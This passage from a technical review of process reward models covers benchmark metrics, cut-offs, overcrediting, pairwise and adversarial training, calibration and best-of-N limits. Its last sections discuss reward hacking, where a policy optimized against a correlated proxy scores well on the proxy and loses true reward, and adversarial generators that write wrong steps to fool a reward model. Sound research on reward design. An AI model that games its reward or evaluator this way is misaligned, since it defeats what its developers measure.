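F1 also counts an error that the PRM places at the wrong step as a miss. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) reports the two separately. Without access to the later steps of a chain, its model located the first error in 49.2% of cases, placed it at the wrong step in 37.6% and missed it in 13.2%. A developer who only wants to discard flawed chains would care about the misses, but one using the PRM to correct them would care about both kinds of failure.

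### Who chooses the cut-off

Most of the PRMs that Zheng and colleagues tested directly predict whether a step is correct. For two Skywork PRMs that return only a score, they chose the cut-off with the highest F1 on the GSM8K subset and used it on every subset. This inflates the two PRMs' results on GSM8K, because they fitted the cut-off to the test labels, and may lower their results on harder problems. With a separately tuned cut-off for OlympiadBench, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM accepted 48.1% of the correct chains instead of 31.9%, and its F1 rose from 22.9 to 27.1.

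Researchers still choose cut-offs in different ways. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) tuned the cut-offs of three PRMs on the MATH subset, while *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) used a fixed 0.5 for its own model. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a similar benchmark for science and logic, set aside 40 chains per subject for tuning, so no test labels were used to choose the cut-off. However, only 20 of the 40 chains are flawed, so one chain changes the accuracy on flawed chains by five percentage points.

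### PRMBench

ProcessBench collects errors that models made on their own, whereas PRMBench consists mostly of errors inserted on purpose. To build *PRMBench*, Song, Su and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rewrite fully correct chains from PRM800K to include a particular kind of error. The benchmark has 6,216 chains and 83,456 labelled steps, including steps after the first error. Volunteers checked a tenth of the chains and approved the changes in more than 92% of those.

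The nine categories fall into three groups:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular reasoning.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false statements made with great confidence.
- Sensitivity covers missing conditions and subtly altered statements, along with alternative solutions that contain no error and that the PRM should accept.

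PRMScore combines two F1 scores, one for recognizing correct steps and one for finding wrong steps. Song and colleagues give the formula with unspecified weights, but *MedPRMBench* (2026), which applies the same metric to medical reasoning, sets both at one half:

PRMScore = ½ × F1 for correct steps + ½ × F1 for wrong steps

The PRM in the example with 900 correct steps would get (94 + 34) / 2 = 64.

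Song and colleagues list random guessing at 50 and conclude that some models do worse than chance. With equal weights, however, tossing a coin for each step would score only about 43, because about 84% of the benchmark's steps are correct. Accepting every step would score about 46. Math-Shepherd's 47.0 is slightly better than either, but not by enough to be useful.

The cut-off matters here too. Song and colleagues applied a specified cut-off to each model, but they report two scores for what appears to be the same Skywork PRM. It scores 65.1 in their main comparison and 36.2 in an analysis of bias, where it accepts only 30.1% of correct steps. They do not explain the difference, but a stricter cut-off in the bias analysis could produce it.

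PRMBench also counts a redundant step as wrong, even if it is true. Shihab and colleagues treated inserting such steps as an edit that leaves the label unchanged, and the ProcessBench instructions do not list redundancy as an error. A PRM that accepts a needless restatement is therefore wrong on PRMBench but not on ProcessBench.

### Scores from 2023 to 2026

| Model | Type | ProcessBench F1 | PRMScore on PRMBench |
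|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd (2023) | PRM | 31.5 | 47.0 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | prompted critic | 61.9 | 66.8 |
| o1-mini (2024) | prompted critic | 87.9 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B (2025) | PRM | 73.0 | 65.5 |
| GPRM-14B (November 2026) | PRM | 75.8 | 74.6 |
| Human volunteers | – | – | 83.8 |

The best PRM in the ProcessBench comparison (Zheng et al., December 2024) scored 56.5. GPRM-14B has the highest scores of any PRM in these comparisons, though on GSM8K its F1 is 74.7, below the 81.8 of Qwen's older PRM. It writes an analysis of each step before judging it, and its input includes both its earlier verdicts and the rest of the chain. That helps on hard problems, but GPRM can't score the newest step of a half-finished chain until someone completes the chain.

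GPRM-14B is still 12 points behind o1-mini on ProcessBench. The comparison by Zhang, Jiao and colleagues includes no reasoning model from 2026, and current models are much better at mathematics than o1-mini was, so o1-mini's 87.9 probably understates what a prompted model can now do. *MedPRMBench* tested newer models on its own medical chains. GPT-5.4 had the highest PRMScore at 75.4, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 73.7. These scores aren't comparable with those in the table because the chains and the subject are different.

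Gadetsky and colleagues trained a PRM without any correctness labels. On ProcessBench, its accuracy at finding the first error in a solution was up to 15 percentage points higher than that of the same base model used as a judge.

### Which wrong steps get through

Single scores like these do not show which mistakes a PRM makes. Agrawal and colleagues listed the acceptance rates behind several PRMBench results.

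| Model | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps accepted | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 95.4% | 69.3% | 65.5 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5% | 78.8% | 60.0 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3% | 49.1% | 64.3 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 82.9% | 41.8% | 66.8 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3% | 26.1% | 50.5 |

Qwen's PRM accepts more than two-thirds of the wrong steps, yet its precision is 89.4%. Accepting every step would give about 84%.

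Qwen's PRM accepts 69.3% of the wrong steps in PRMBench, but some of these are merely redundant, which makes the figure look worse than it is. Redundant and circular steps make up roughly 28% of the wrong steps. Even if the model accepted all of them, it must also have accepted about 58% of the rest.

GenPRM-7B makes the opposite error, rejecting almost half of the correct steps. This may be partly due to how Agrawal and colleagues ran it, since Zhang, Jiao and colleagues list a PRMScore of 67.4 for the same model, 17 points higher.

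Overcrediting is also common outside mathematics. Sun and colleagues found that PRMs tended to overlook errors in science and logic, while prompted language models tended to report errors that weren't there. One exception is Med-PRM-Reward, a PRM for medical reasoning, which caught 83.8% of the wrong steps in *MedPRMBench* but often rejected correct ones.

### Why PRMs accept too much

Agrawal and colleagues attribute these high scores to the training data. In PRM800K, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the chains are, because one wrong step makes a chain incorrect. A PRM is usually trained on each step separately, with a loss that compares its score with the step's label. If it can't distinguish a step from the others, the score that minimizes this loss is the overall share of correct steps, about 0.73. With a cut-off of 0.5, the PRM then accepts every such step.

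This account is plausible but incomplete. For the PRM with the 69.3% false positive rate, Zhang and colleagues combined Monte Carlo training labels with labels from a language model judge instead of using PRM800K's. Monte Carlo labelling has its own bias towards acceptance because its hard labels are lenient.

An experiment by Agrawal and colleagues also suggests that imbalance isn't the whole cause. They fine-tuned Qwen's PRM on matched pairs of one correct and one wrong step, which balanced the data, but kept the ordinary loss, which treats each step separately. The false positive rate fell only from 69.3% to 67.3%. When they trained on the same pairs with a loss that compares the two steps, the rate fell to 61.8%.

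### Training on pairs

That comparison is the basis of their method, PRISM. Both steps in a pair follow the same earlier steps, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

loss = −log σ(score of correct step − score of wrong step)

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the correct step scores 0.85 and the wrong one 0.80, ordinary training pushes the 0.80 hard towards 0, even though the correct step already scores higher, while the pairwise loss only widens the gap between the two scores.

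PRM800K supplied about 26,000 pairs. To get more, Agrawal and colleagues took a later step from the same chain and treated it as a wrong continuation. In the pens problem, for example, a model that has only found the total of 60 pens should not go straight to sharing 42. This brought the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels.

They trained on 132,000 of the pairs, starting with large score gaps and moving to small ones. They discarded pairs in which the PRM scored the wrong step higher, because they considered these too difficult to learn from reliably. This choice is odd for a method meant to reduce overcrediting, since it removes the clearest examples of the problem.

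| Training of Qwen's PRM | False positives | False negatives | Precision | PRMScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 69.3% | 4.3% | 89.4% | 65.5 |
| 132,000 pairs, ordinary loss | 67.0% | 6.0% | 89.6% | 65.6 |
| 12,000 pairs, pairwise loss | 61.1% | 7.1% | 89.0% | 67.0 |
| PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 91.9% | 68.0 |

PRISM cuts the false positive rate by 22 percentage points, but precision rises by only 2.5 points and the false negative rate roughly triples. Because most steps are correct, the added rejections outnumber the errors avoided: out of 1,000 PRMBench steps, PRISM accepts about 35 fewer wrong ones but rejects about 70 more correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues consider this trade worthwhile because accepting a wrong step can steer selection and training towards flawed reasoning, whereas rejecting a correct one mainly slows the search.

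A stricter cut-off would also lower false positives and raise false negatives, without any training. Training with the pairwise loss could have the same effect by lowering all the scores, because adding a constant to both scores in a pair leaves the loss unchanged. Agrawal and colleagues therefore plotted the two error rates at many cut-offs, and PRISM had the better trade-off. This is stronger evidence of improvement than the fall to 47.1% at one cut-off.

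The mathematical argument is less convincing because it assumes that pairwise training raises the scores of correct steps and lowers those of wrong ones by the same amount. If that were true, PRISM would accept more correct steps at the same cut-off, but it accepts fewer.

The benefit disappears on ProcessBench. Agrawal and colleagues write that PRISM improves F1 on both benchmarks, but in their appendix, the average F1 over the four ProcessBench subsets falls from 73.0 to 72.3 after the final round of training. On the OlympiadBench subset, PRISM found more of the first errors (58.5%, up from 54.6%) but accepted fewer of the correct chains (72.6%, down from 85.5%).

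The benchmarks give different results partly because PRMBench scores individual steps, whereas ProcessBench credits a correct chain only if the PRM accepts every step. If a PRM wrongly rejects 4.3% of correct steps, and these errors are independent, it accepts a correct eight-step chain 70% of the time. If it wrongly rejects 12.7%, it accepts the chain only 34% of the time. Real errors are not independent, and PRMBench steps differ from those in ProcessBench, but a small increase in wrongly rejected steps can still make a PRM reject many more long, correct chains.

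### Training against an opponent

PRISM takes its wrong steps from existing chains, whereas *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) uses a second language model, the generator, to write new ones. The generator receives a correct step and tries to rewrite it so that it is wrong but the PRM still accepts it. The generator gets 1 point if it succeeds, 0 if the PRM rejects the wrong step and −1 if the rewritten step is still correct. The PRM gets 1 point for judging a step correctly and −1 for judging it incorrectly.

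The generator and the PRM take turns training, each for five updates while the other stays fixed. Half of the PRM's examples are correct steps from the MATH dataset. The other half come from current and earlier versions of the generator, so that the PRM can still detect older kinds of errors. In one problem about rolling dice, the generator first miscounted the odd faces and later learned to take a plain average of probabilities where the problem needed a weighted one.

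This game needs a way to tell whether a rewritten step is really wrong. The lay summary of *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, written for the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference, describes a fast set of automatic mathematical checks. According to the paper, these compare the step with a reference solution by text similarity, the nouns and numbers it contains, and the order of its operations. A correct step that uses a different method could fail this comparison, and the PRM would then learn to reject valid reasoning.

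Juneja and colleagues report that their training method gives better accuracy, precision, recall and F1 than other methods on part of the PRM800K test set. Their main results do not include ProcessBench or PRMBench, so it is unclear whether their PRM accepts fewer wrong steps than PRISM. They mostly measured how well the PRM guided other models. They report an average gain of 3.4 percentage points over the best PRM trained by another method, but a simple average of their individual benchmark results gives a gain of about 2.3 points.

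The PRM still accepted some solutions that applied a theorem without checking its conditions. In one, the solver used the alternating series test, which requires terms that switch sign, on a series whose terms did not. Juneja and colleagues suspect that the generator rarely produced errors of this kind, perhaps because it was too small. If they are right, the errors the PRM misses depend on the errors the generator can produce. They did find that a larger generator helped more than a larger PRM.

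### What a cut-off hides

ProcessBench and PRMBench reduce each score to accept or reject, so a change that doesn't cross the cut-off has no effect on their results. Suppose a PRM accepts steps that score 0.5 or more. Four correct steps score 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5, and four wrong steps score 0.6, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. The table shows what happens if every score rises by the same amount.

| Added to every score | True positive rate | False positive rate | Precision | AUROC |
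|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 25% | 80% | 0.94 |
| 0.05 | 100% | 25% | 80% | 0.94 |
| 0.10 | 100% | 50% | 67% | 0.94 |

Adding 0.05 to every score changes no decisions. Adding 0.10 brings the wrong step at 0.4 up to the cut-off and doubles the false positive rate, though raising the cut-off to 0.6 would restore the original decisions. AUROC, calculated here over steps, stays the same in both cases. A rise in the false positive rate can therefore mean that the PRM has become worse at telling right steps from wrong ones, or only that its scores have moved relative to the cut-off.

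Neither benchmark compares a chain's score before and after a label-preserving edit. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM was still the strongest model in the September 2026 ProcessBench comparison in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, but it also had the highest inflation rate when Shihab and colleagues inserted restatements.

The benchmarks also don't test whether a PRM ranks the answers to one problem correctly. If a PRM gives 0.95 to every step of a correct chain and 0.90 to every step of a flawed one, it accepts both at a cut-off of 0.5, which is wrong for the flawed chain. Best-of-N would still choose the correct chain. If the scores were 0.45 and 0.40, the PRM would reject both chains, and best-of-N would make the same choice.

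## Whether scores match the real chance of success

Ranking answers requires only that better chains score higher. Other uses require the score to match the real chance of success. For example, a developer might abandon a chain once that chance drops below 10%, or use the score to decide how many more answers to sample. A PRM is calibrated if 80% of continuations from partial solutions it scores 0.8 end in the right answer, and likewise for every other score.

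Researchers estimate the chance of success by having a model complete the solution many times, as they do for Monte Carlo labels, so the chance depends on which model they use. Park and colleagues tested six policies whose single-attempt success rates on MATH500 ranged from 22.6% to 79.9%. A PRM given only the question must score all six policies the same, so its average score will differ from at least one of those two rates by about 0.29 or more.

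### Splitting the Brier score

The Brier score is the average squared difference between a predicted probability and the outcome, coded as 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower is better. In 1973 Murphy showed that it splits into three parts, and Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives a short derivation. If all predictions with the same score form a group, then:

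Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

- calibration error = the average of (score − success rate in its group)²
- resolution = the average of (success rate in the group − overall success rate)²
- uncertainty = overall success rate × (1 − overall success rate)

Inflated scores increase the calibration error. Resolution is high when different scores correspond to very different success rates. Uncertainty depends only on the test set.

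Suppose a PRM scores half of the partial solutions 0.7 and the other half 0.3, and these succeed 70% and 30% of the time, respectively. The table shows this PRM and four altered versions, with AUROC calculated over single completions.

| Scores | Calibration error | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.5 for everything | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
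| 0.15 added | 0.0225 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.2325 | 0.70 |
| 0.20 added | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
| The two scores swapped | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.30 |

A constant score equal to the overall success rate is perfectly calibrated but useless for ranking. Adding 0.15 to every score from a calibrated PRM damages the calibration but leaves the ranking intact. Adding 0.20 instead can raise the PRM's Brier score to 0.25, which is also the Brier score of the constant score when the success rate is 50%. The Brier score alone is therefore not enough to distinguish a PRM with inflated scores from one whose scores do not separate good partial solutions from bad ones.

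Resolution differs slightly from ranking ability. In the last row, swapping the scores ranks the partial solutions backwards, but resolution stays at 0.04 because the two groups still have different success rates. The mistake appears as calibration error instead.

PRMs rarely give exactly the same score twice, so researchers group similar scores into bins. If they replace each score with its bin's average, the three terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score. Siegert avoids this by calculating the calibration error as the improvement in the Brier score after recalibration. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every strictly proper score, meaning any measure whose expected value is best only when the forecaster reports the true probabilities.

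### What recalibration can change

Recalibration replaces each score with a better estimate of the chance of success. In the example with 0.20 added, changing 0.9 to 0.7 and 0.5 to 0.3 removes all the calibration error and lowers the Brier score to 0.21. No adjustment based on the score alone can lower it further. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado (2026), in *Decomposing Probabilistic Scores*, prove that in general such an adjustment can at best remove the calibration error, because it cannot recover information that the score has lost. Zhu and Ebert similarly argue that statistical correction can in principle always fix the calibration of probability forecasts, but not their resolution.

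A strictly increasing adjustment to a PRM's scores leaves AUROC unchanged, so it can correct scores that are too high, but not a PRM that scores wrong answers above correct ones.

Recalibrating step scores before averaging them can change which chain ranks higher, even if the step scores themselves stay in the same order. Suppose one chain has step scores of 0.9 and 0.3, and another has 0.65 and 0.65. The second has the higher mean, 0.65 against 0.60. If recalibration squares every step score, the first chain's mean becomes 0.45 and the second's becomes 0.42, so the first now ranks higher. The minimum and last-step rules do not have this problem, because each uses only one score from each chain.

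### How far the scores are off

Park and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B on MATH500 and on 60 much harder problems from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME). To recalibrate the PRMs, they had each policy write eight chains for each of 500 problems from the MATH training set, then complete every partial chain eight times.

The table shows the Brier scores for Qwen's PRM before and after recalibration. The R1 policies are Llama and Qwen models trained on the output of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1.

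| Policy | MATH500: success rate | MATH500: Brier score | AIME: success rate | AIME: Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.241 → 0.069 | 0.4% | 0.194 → 0.003 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.205 → 0.121 | 2.7% | 0.227 → 0.041 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.161 → 0.089 | 7.8% | 0.385 → 0.078 |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.154 → 0.127 | 9.3% | 0.330 → 0.073 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.148 → 0.083 | 14.1% | 0.414 → 0.069 |
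| Qwen-2.5-7B | 79.9% | 0.101 → 0.082 | 8.9% | 0.289 → 0.072 |

Scores that were too high caused most of the original error, accounting for 71% to 92% of the Brier score on MATH500 and at least 96% on AIME.

Park and colleagues conclude that overestimation is worse for weaker policies. On MATH500, the error fell with each stronger policy. On AIME, the order was nearly reversed, with the largest error for R1-Qwen-7B, the strongest policy, and the smallest for Llama-3.2-1B. One possible reason is that a very weak policy makes obvious mistakes on AIME problems, which the PRM scores low, while a better one writes plausible reasoning that still fails. If so, the error depends on how convincing the failures look as well as on how hard the problem is for the policy.

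These Brier scores are not comparable with those in the worked example, because Park and colleagues compared each reward model score with the share of eight completions that succeeded instead of with single outcomes. A perfect forecast would get close to zero by this measure but would not reach it, because the sampling error in eight completions adds 0.031 when the true chance is 0.5.

The lowest Brier score in the table, the recalibrated PRM's 0.003 for Llama-3.2-1B on AIME, is also easy to get close to. The model solves these problems 0.4% of the time, so giving everything a score of 0 would probably result in a Brier score of about 0.004 or less.

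### Recalibrating with quantiles

Park and colleagues fine-tuned a small number of the PRM's weights and replaced its single score with three estimates, the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the chance of success. The 10% quantile is a cautious estimate that the real chance should exceed nine times out of ten. To train an estimate r of the quantile β against a measured success rate p, they used this loss:

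- β × (p − r) if the estimate is too low
- (1 − β) × (r − p) if the estimate is too high

For the 10% quantile, the penalty for an overestimate is therefore nine times the penalty for an equally large underestimate. The Brier scores after recalibration use the 50% quantile.

The fine-tuned PRM can use the text of the problem as well as the old score, so it can gain resolution. The table does not show how much of the improvement came from lower scores and how much from better recognition of hard problems. The expected calibration error (ECE) fell for every policy on both test sets. ECE averages the gap between score and success rate over bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. But when all bins had equal weight, the error rose slightly on MATH500 for Qwen-2.5-7B and R1-Qwen-7B.

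Three standard methods did worse, especially on AIME. Temperature scaling divides the difference between the PRM's raw outputs for "good" and "bad" by a constant. This can move a score of 0.9 towards 0.5 but never below it, so it can't correct the score when the real chance is 0.1. Isotonic regression fits a non-decreasing curve from scores to success rates, and histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate in its bin. Both can be fitted to correct 0.9 to 0.7 on MATH problems, but they will then apply the same correction to AIME problems, where the real chance may be 0.1. These methods often helped with Llama-3.2-1B, whose chances the PRM overestimated more uniformly.

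### Deciding how many answers to sample

Park and colleagues used the recalibrated scores to give hard problems more attempts than easy ones. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number needed for a chance C of at least one right answer is:

N = log(1 − C) / log(1 − p), rounded up

To have a 99% chance of at least one right answer, the policy needs two attempts at a problem with p = 0.9 and 44 at one with p = 0.1. If a PRM gives the harder problem a score of 0.9, the policy gets only two attempts, and its chance falls to 19%. Overestimation therefore makes a right answer less likely here, even if the PRM ranks answers perfectly.

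They set C to 0.99, allowed at most 64 attempts, and used the 10% quantile as a cautious estimate of p. They used the recalibrated PRM to set the number of attempts and the original PRM to pick the answer. With Qwen's PRM on MATH500, this took 23% to 64% of the attempts that a fixed 64 per problem would have used, and accuracy was 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points lower. Without recalibration, the PRM overestimated the chance of success so much that nearly every problem got a single attempt, and accuracy was no better than without a PRM. On AIME, the method saved less than 10% of attempts because the recalibrated PRM correctly rated most problems as hard.

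Park and colleagues describe ReasonEval, another PRM in the experiment, as already fairly well calibrated, but it was poor at picking answers. When it chose among 64 answers from R1-Llama-8B on MATH500, accuracy fell from 67.3% for a single attempt to 53.0%. Qwen's PRM raised accuracy to 82.4% despite its worse calibration.

### Newer methods

Quantiles trained separately can end up in the wrong order, such as a 90% quantile below the 50% quantile. Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald (2026), in *Distributional Process Reward Models*, avoid this by learning the whole distribution of success chances as one increasing curve. On AIME, their method reduced the Brier score of Qwen's PRM by an average of 66%, compared with 47% for their version of quantile regression. Their starting Brier scores are much higher than those of Park and colleagues for the same PRM and policies (0.716 against 0.414 for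 R1-Qwen-7B), so only comparisons within each paper are safe.

Ma and colleagues warn that the result depends on how well the original PRM ranks. With ReasonEval and Qwen-2.5-7B on MATH500, their method worsened the Brier score from 0.143 to 0.216, even though the test data included problems used for training.

Qiao and colleagues trained several scoring heads on one PRM, gave more weight to the heads that best explained held-out completions, and then shifted weight towards the heads that gave lower scores. They tested this method on four benchmarks of questions about images and estimated success rates from 16 completions.

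| PRM | Brier score | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PRM | 0.209 | 55.0% |
| BetaPRM | 0.225 | 55.7% |
| DreamPRM | 0.230 | 55.6% |
| Their method, BayesianPRM | 0.173 | 56.5% |

BetaPRM and DreamPRM were less well calibrated than the standard PRM but picked answers at least as well. The differences in accuracy were small compared with the variation between training runs, but there is no sign that worse calibration hurt selection.

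Shifting towards lower scores reduced the part of the Brier score due to overestimation from 0.195 to 0.148, but it increased the part due to underestimation from 0.015 to 0.026. This shift helps overall when the policy is weaker than the model that produced the training labels, but it could make calibration worse for a stronger policy.

BetaPRM, from *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability*, adds an estimate of how uncertain each score is. It predicts a mean μ and a concentration κ, which give the uncertainty as a standard deviation:

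σ = √(μ(1 − μ) / (κ + 1))

A score of 0.7 has a σ of 0.20 if κ is 4 and 0.05 if κ is 99. The program stops sampling when the best answer stays ahead after allowing for this uncertainty. This method used 17% to 34% fewer tokens (the units of text that a model generates) than always sampling 16 answers, and it was slightly more accurate. A PRM can therefore help show which scores to trust even when the scores are poorly calibrated.

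### Is this a fair test of a PRM that judges steps?

Suppose R1-Qwen-7B begins an AIME problem with a correct step. A PRM that judges steps should score it close to 1, but the policy solves such problems only 14% of the time, so the test would record a large overestimate even though the score was right. Under the step-judging definition that Gadetsky and colleagues use, much of the "overconfidence" on AIME may not be an error.

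The objection applies somewhat to Qwen's PRM, which was trained partly on a judge's labels. It applies less to Math-Shepherd, which was trained to predict success and still overestimated it. Hard labels, which mark a step as good if any completion from it succeeds, could explain part of this overestimate. A PRM that perfectly fitted hard labels from eight completions would give 0.94 to a step from which the completer succeeds only 30% of the time.

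It is fair to test a PRM's scores against actual success rates whenever the scores are used as chances of success, as they are in the formula for the number of attempts, however the PRM was trained. Recalibration turns the scores from ratings of individual steps into predictions of success, so it makes sense to keep the original scores for finding mistakes.

A PRM that judges steps is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the steps it scores 0.9 are correct. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) tests this on ProcessBench with a general judging model that answers whether a given step is correct. Recalibrating the model with 100 labels reduced its ECE from 0.073 to 0.011. This approach does not depend on a completing model, but it needs process labels.

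## What the scores do when used to pick answers or train a model

Researchers most often test a PRM by its best-of-N accuracy, which is how often the chain it picks out of N has the right final answer. The test needs only an answer key and measures something developers want. But Zhang and colleagues found that it is a poor test of whether a PRM can judge steps, using PRMs they trained on Monte Carlo, judge and human labels. They used Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct to generate eight chains for each problem in seven benchmarks, and picked the chain with the highest product of step scores.

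| Training labels | Best-of-8 accuracy | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | 65.9% | 40.1 |
| Judge | 65.3% | 46.5 |
| Human (PRM800K) | 64.9% | 56.5 |

The two measures rank the PRMs in opposite order. One PRM is much better than another at finding errors, but their best-of-8 accuracy differs by only one point. More than two-thirds of that point comes from Minerva Math, a set of 272 problems on which the Monte Carlo PRM picked 13 more right answers than the PRM trained on human labels. On the other six benchmarks, the Monte Carlo PRM's lead averages 0.4 points.

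None of the three did as well as majority voting (66.2%), which takes the most common of the eight answers and needs no PRM. At least one of the eight answers was right on 74.7% of problems, so a better selector could have scored higher.

Other models show the same weak link between the two measures. A PRM from RLHFlow also reached 64.9% in best-of-8, but its F1 was only 26.6. Qwen's 72-billion-parameter PRM reached 69.3% with an F1 of 78.3, while an outcome reward model of the same size reached 68.9% with an F1 of 38.9. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, however, did best on both measures among PRMs of about its size. Ding and colleagues compared several PRMs on a shared set of answers to four benchmarks. Qwen's PRM reached 70.1% and two RLHFlow PRMs reached 68.7% and 69.0%, while majority voting reached 68.7%.

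### Why best-of-N rewards tolerance of bad reasoning

Because best-of-N checks only final answers, a strict PRM can score lower than a tolerant one. If the candidates include a sound chain, a PRM that judges every step correctly will pick it and get the answer right. On a hard problem, there may be no sound chain. Suppose all eight candidates contain a wrong step, but three still reach the right answer. A strict PRM that gives every flawed chain the same low score leaves the choice to chance, so it will be right 3 times in 8. A PRM that ignores the flaws but gives higher scores to plausible answers could be right every time.

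Strictness therefore lowers accuracy mainly on problems where every candidate solution contains a wrong step. Such problems may be common on hard benchmarks, since more than half of the Omni-MATH solutions in ProcessBench that reach the right answer contain a wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues tested PRMs on the 521 ProcessBench chains that reach the right answer but contain a wrong step. All seven PRMs from other groups located the wrong step in less than 30% of cases, and the Qwen team's PRM trained on human labels located it in 38.2%. Only the two PRMs the team released located it in more than half, at 53.9% and 58.1%. These averages give the seven GSM8K chains as much weight as the 259 from Omni-MATH. Counting every chain equally lowers the figure for Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM from 27.8% to 16.5%. Flagging a different step also counted as a miss, so some of the missed chains may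 still have received low scores.

Math-Shepherd, Skywork's 7-billion-parameter PRM and both versions of EurusPRM each gave their lowest score to the final step in more than 40% of responses. Under the minimum rule, the score of that step, which states the answer, becomes the score of the whole response. Zhang and colleagues conclude that optimizing PRMs for best-of-N has shifted them towards judging outcomes.

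The training labels could produce the same pattern without any such optimization. A Monte Carlo estimate can stay fairly high after a mistake while the completer might still recover, then drop to zero once the chain reaches a wrong answer. EurusPRM's step scores also come from a model trained on labels for whole responses.

### The limit on best-of-N accuracy

Agrawal and colleagues worked out how much false positives can cost when a scorer only accepts or rejects chains. Best-of-N then picks at random from the accepted chains. Let p be the share of the policy's chains that are correct, a the scorer's false positive rate over whole chains, and b its false negative rate. The accepted chains consist of two groups:

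- correct chains, which make up p(1 − b) of everything the policy writes
- wrong chains, which make up (1 − p)a

As N grows, the chance that the scorer rejects all N chains shrinks to zero. Accuracy therefore tends to the share of accepted chains that are correct:

limit = p(1 − b) / (p(1 − b) + (1 − p)a)

If the scorer never rejects a correct chain, b is 0 and the limit is p / (p + (1 − p)a). With p = 0.3 and a = 0.5, the limit is 0.46, however many chains the policy writes.

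Agrawal and colleagues contrast this ceiling with the effect of false negatives, which they say only slow the approach to perfect accuracy. Their proof covers the case where a is 0. Whenever a is above zero, false negatives lower the limit as well, because rejecting correct chains leaves the wrong ones with a larger share of those accepted. The odds make this easier to see:

odds of a right answer in the limit = p / (1 − p) × (1 − b) / a

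Accepting half as many correct chains does exactly as much damage as accepting twice as many wrong ones.

The next table puts the error rates of Qwen's PRM, before and after PRISM training, into the formula with p = 0.3.

| PRM | a | b | Limit if b were 0 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | 69.3% | 4.3% | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| After PRISM | 47.1% | 12.7% | 0.48 | 0.44 |

PRISM raises the limit by 0.07. The gain would have been 0.09 if neither row had any false negatives, so the extra rejections of correct steps reduced the gain by about a quarter.

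This is only an illustration, because the rates are for steps and the formula needs rates for chains. The two can be related under strong assumptions: the scorer accepts a chain only if it accepts every step, its errors are independent, and all chains have the same length. The correct steps then cancel out, and each wrong step in a flawed chain multiplies the odds by (1 − b) / a. With one wrong step per flawed chain, the limits are again 0.37 and 0.44. With two, they are 0.45 and 0.60. Real errors are not independent, so these figures don't predict how accurate either PRM would be.

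The best-of-N experiments by Agrawal and colleagues do not test the formula either, because they used the variant that adds up the scores of all chains with the same answer. This kind of vote can exceed the limit. With p = 0.3 and the first row's rates, 29% of the policy's chains are correct and accepted, and 49% are wrong and accepted. If the accepted wrong chains are spread evenly over five different answers, each answer gets about 10%, and the right answer wins almost every large vote. The largest gains Agrawal and colleagues report are 33% for best-of-N and 22% for guided search.

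### Why a correlation need not survive optimization

Most PRMs give graded scores, so best-of-N selection with a large N picks the highest-scoring chain rather than a random acceptable one. Consider a problem on which half the policy's chains are correct. The correct ones score 0.7 and nearly all the wrong ones score 0.3, but one chain in every 1,000 is wrong and scores 0.99. The correlation between score and correctness is still 0.99. With N = 8, such a chain appears 0.8% of the time, so it hardly affects accuracy. With N = 1,000, it appears 63% of the time and is selected whenever it does. A policy trained until it wrote only its highest-scoring chain would always be wrong on this problem.

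A positive correlation does guarantee some improvement if optimization is gentle enough. Let S be the score and Y the 1/0 correctness label, and suppose training multiplies the probability of each chain by 1 + c × (S − average score), where c is a small positive number. The accuracy of the policy then changes by:

c × cov(S, Y)

This is positive whenever score and correctness are positively correlated. Training changes which chains the policy writes for each problem, not which problems it faces, so the relevant covariance is between score and correctness across chains for the same problem. Stronger optimization concentrates probability on the highest-scoring chains, so the result depends on how many of those are correct. Ordinary test sets contain few such chains, so they have little effect on the correlation.

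*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking using this idea. It calls a reward a proxy if it correlates with the true reward on the behaviour of a starting policy. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy gets less true reward than the starting policy did. In the paper's traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was short journeys. The two were correlated in ordinary driving, but the optimized policy stopped cars on the slip roads to keep motorway traffic moving freely.

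They also proved a lower bound on the true gain. In terms of PRM scores, if r is the correlation under the starting policy, then:

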